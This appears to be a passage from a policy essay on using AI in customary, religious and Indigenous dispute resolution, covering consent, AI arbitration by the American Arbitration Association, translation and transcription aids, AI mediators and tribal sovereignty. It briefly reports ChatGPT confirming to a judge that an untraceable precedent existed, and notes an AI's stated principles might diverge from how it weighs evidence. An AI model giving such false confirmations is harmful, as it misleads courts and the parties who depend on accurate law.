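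The refusal protects a woman from having a court enforce a religious award she accepted under pressure. But she may still obey a religious ruling at home, where none of Boyd's safeguards apply. Shared jurisdiction, as Shachar proposes, would keep more of these tribunals in public view but would also give some of their rulings the force of law. Which is better depends largely on how many women would use the religious forum anyway, and neither Boyd nor the government had good figures on that.

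An AI arbitrator would make consent harder to judge. When Tsakani taps "I agree" on her phone, the AI cannot see her brother-in-law standing beside her. It might state the principles it will apply, as Boyd wanted religious arbitrators to do, but that statement might not match how it weighs her evidence. Her children would also have to live with the result, though they never agreed to the arbitration.

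South Africa's Arbitration Act of 1965 does not allow arbitration of matrimonial disputes or questions of status, so Tsakani and her in-laws cannot give a person or an AI the power to make a binding award on whether she was married.

### An AI arbitrator for builders

The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers disputes, has come closer to letting a machine decide. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, describes the AI arbitrator that it introduced in November 2025:

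1. The AI reads both sides' submissions.
2. It summarises them, and the parties check the summary.
3. It drafts an award.
4. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and finalises it.

The system takes only low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. Milo does not give the number of awards, but even a large number would be poor evidence of how the system would handle family land disputes. A builder and a customer can give the AI their contract and invoices and never have to meet again. Tsakani's case depends on what her husband's aunt remembers, and the losing side will still live nearby.

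The second step is worth copying, though. A court that used AI to summarise evidence of custom could send each witness the summary and ask for corrections before anyone relied on it.

Human reviewers protect the parties only if they actually review the draft. Milo recalls a South African appeal about an award he had first drafted as the arbitrator's assistant. The court asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", and upheld the award because he had. Milo adds that a Quebec court reportedly set aside an award in 2026 because the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI. A magistrate with forty files and a fluent draft ruling for each could gradually come to do the same without intending to.

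### Helping people decide

AI can do many useful tasks while leaving the decision to people. Jakkie Wessels, a senior judicial officer in Limpopo quoted by the Blavatnik School of Government, wants AI for interpreting and transcription because a lack of these services delays cases. She finds current tools quite limited, especially for less common languages.

| Task | How AI could help | What a person has to check |
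|---|---|---|
| Translation | Hearings could go ahead without waiting for an interpreter | The words on which the case depends, such as "tell" and "ask" |
| Records | A cheap transcript would help someone who appeals | Whether speakers recognise their words, and what should stay private |
| Past decisions | A chief's court could see how it settled similar disputes | Whether each decision exists, comes from the same community and still reflects its practice |
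| Rights | The AI could warn that nobody may evict a widow without a court order | Whether the right applies to these facts |
| Witnesses' accounts | The AI could show where the accounts agree and differ | The full statements, including those that fit no pattern |

The translation check could decide a case like Mayelane. A Tsonga witness may say that a husband must speak to his first wife, and an English translation could imply either that he must inform her or that he must ask her permission. CEPEJ warns that translation tools choose words by probability, and recommends human experts in sensitive cases.

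A person also has to check the output against something other than AI. In a January 2025 case that Mawson describes, a judge asked ChatGPT about a precedent the court could not find, and ChatGPT confirmed that it existed. In August 2026, in Absa Bank v Masina, another judge had a chatbot match a borrower's car payments to the bank's ledger, disclosed this, and checked the result himself. That use is easy to defend because he had the payments and the ledger to check it against. The nearest equivalent check for custom is to ask the people who live by it.

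An AI mediator raises fewer objections than an AI arbitrator, because the parties can reject what it proposes. Australia's government-supported Amica, which CEPEJ lists, is meant for separating couples who are on good terms. It suggests how they could divide their property, based on the length of the relationship, their contributions and their future needs. In a customary dispute, whoever likes the suggestion best could use it to put pressure on the other party. If the AI proposed that Tsakani keep 40% of the savings, her brother-in-law could cite that figure to the family as evidence that 60% would be too much for her.

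An AI also cannot do what a Navajo peacemaker does when he challenges a relative's excuses in front of the family. It could help the person who runs the meeting, for instance by relaying offers between people who are afraid to sit in the same room, or by reading draft terms aloud to someone who cannot read. The person in charge should be somebody both sides can complain to afterwards.

### When a nation chooses the machine

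The argument from customary authority allows a community to adopt an AI itself. A tribal government in the United States that adopted one for its own court would be exercising its sovereignty, since deciding who may hear a case is part of self-government. Outsiders who thought the choice unwise would have no right to reverse it. The reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez, such as the harm outside lawsuits do to tribal forums, would apply here too.

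Federal law sets limits. The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 requires tribes to give people due process, although federal courts can rarely enforce this. Since 2010, to imprison someone for more than a year for one offence, a tribe has needed a judge with legal training and a licence to practise law, and an AI has no such licence. In family and property disputes, a tribe may also need outsiders to cooperate. In Wilson v. Marchington (1997), a federal appeal court held that federal courts must not enforce a tribal judgment if the defendant did not receive due process. A bank outside the reservation could use that rule to resist an AI's order to release a dead man's savings.

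A community in Colombia could face a similar obstacle. The Constitutional Court requires Indigenous authorities to follow their existing procedural rules, so they could hardly bring in an AI just for one unpopular defendant's case. They could openly adopt one for future cases, but state judges might still object.

Ownership of the technology matters as much as the right to adopt it. CEPEJ wants courts to run AI on publicly controlled infrastructure and to be able to change suppliers without losing functions. An Indigenous nation has even more reason to insist on this. If a company in California updates the model and widows start losing cases they would have won last year, the company has changed how the nation's law works without a vote by anyone in the nation.

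A nation could also, for example, let a model search its legal code and transcribe hearings in its own language but ban it from peacemaking sessions. Te Hiku Media's control over its recordings shows that an Indigenous organisation can set such terms for its own data, though a small nation may not be able to afford its own system.

Who in the nation makes the choice also matters. A council that introduced an AI judge and then heard complaints about it would be judging its own decision. Members have better reason to accept the AI if all of them, including those who live outside the territory, can vote on it first, and if anyone who loses a case can have people from the nation rehear it.
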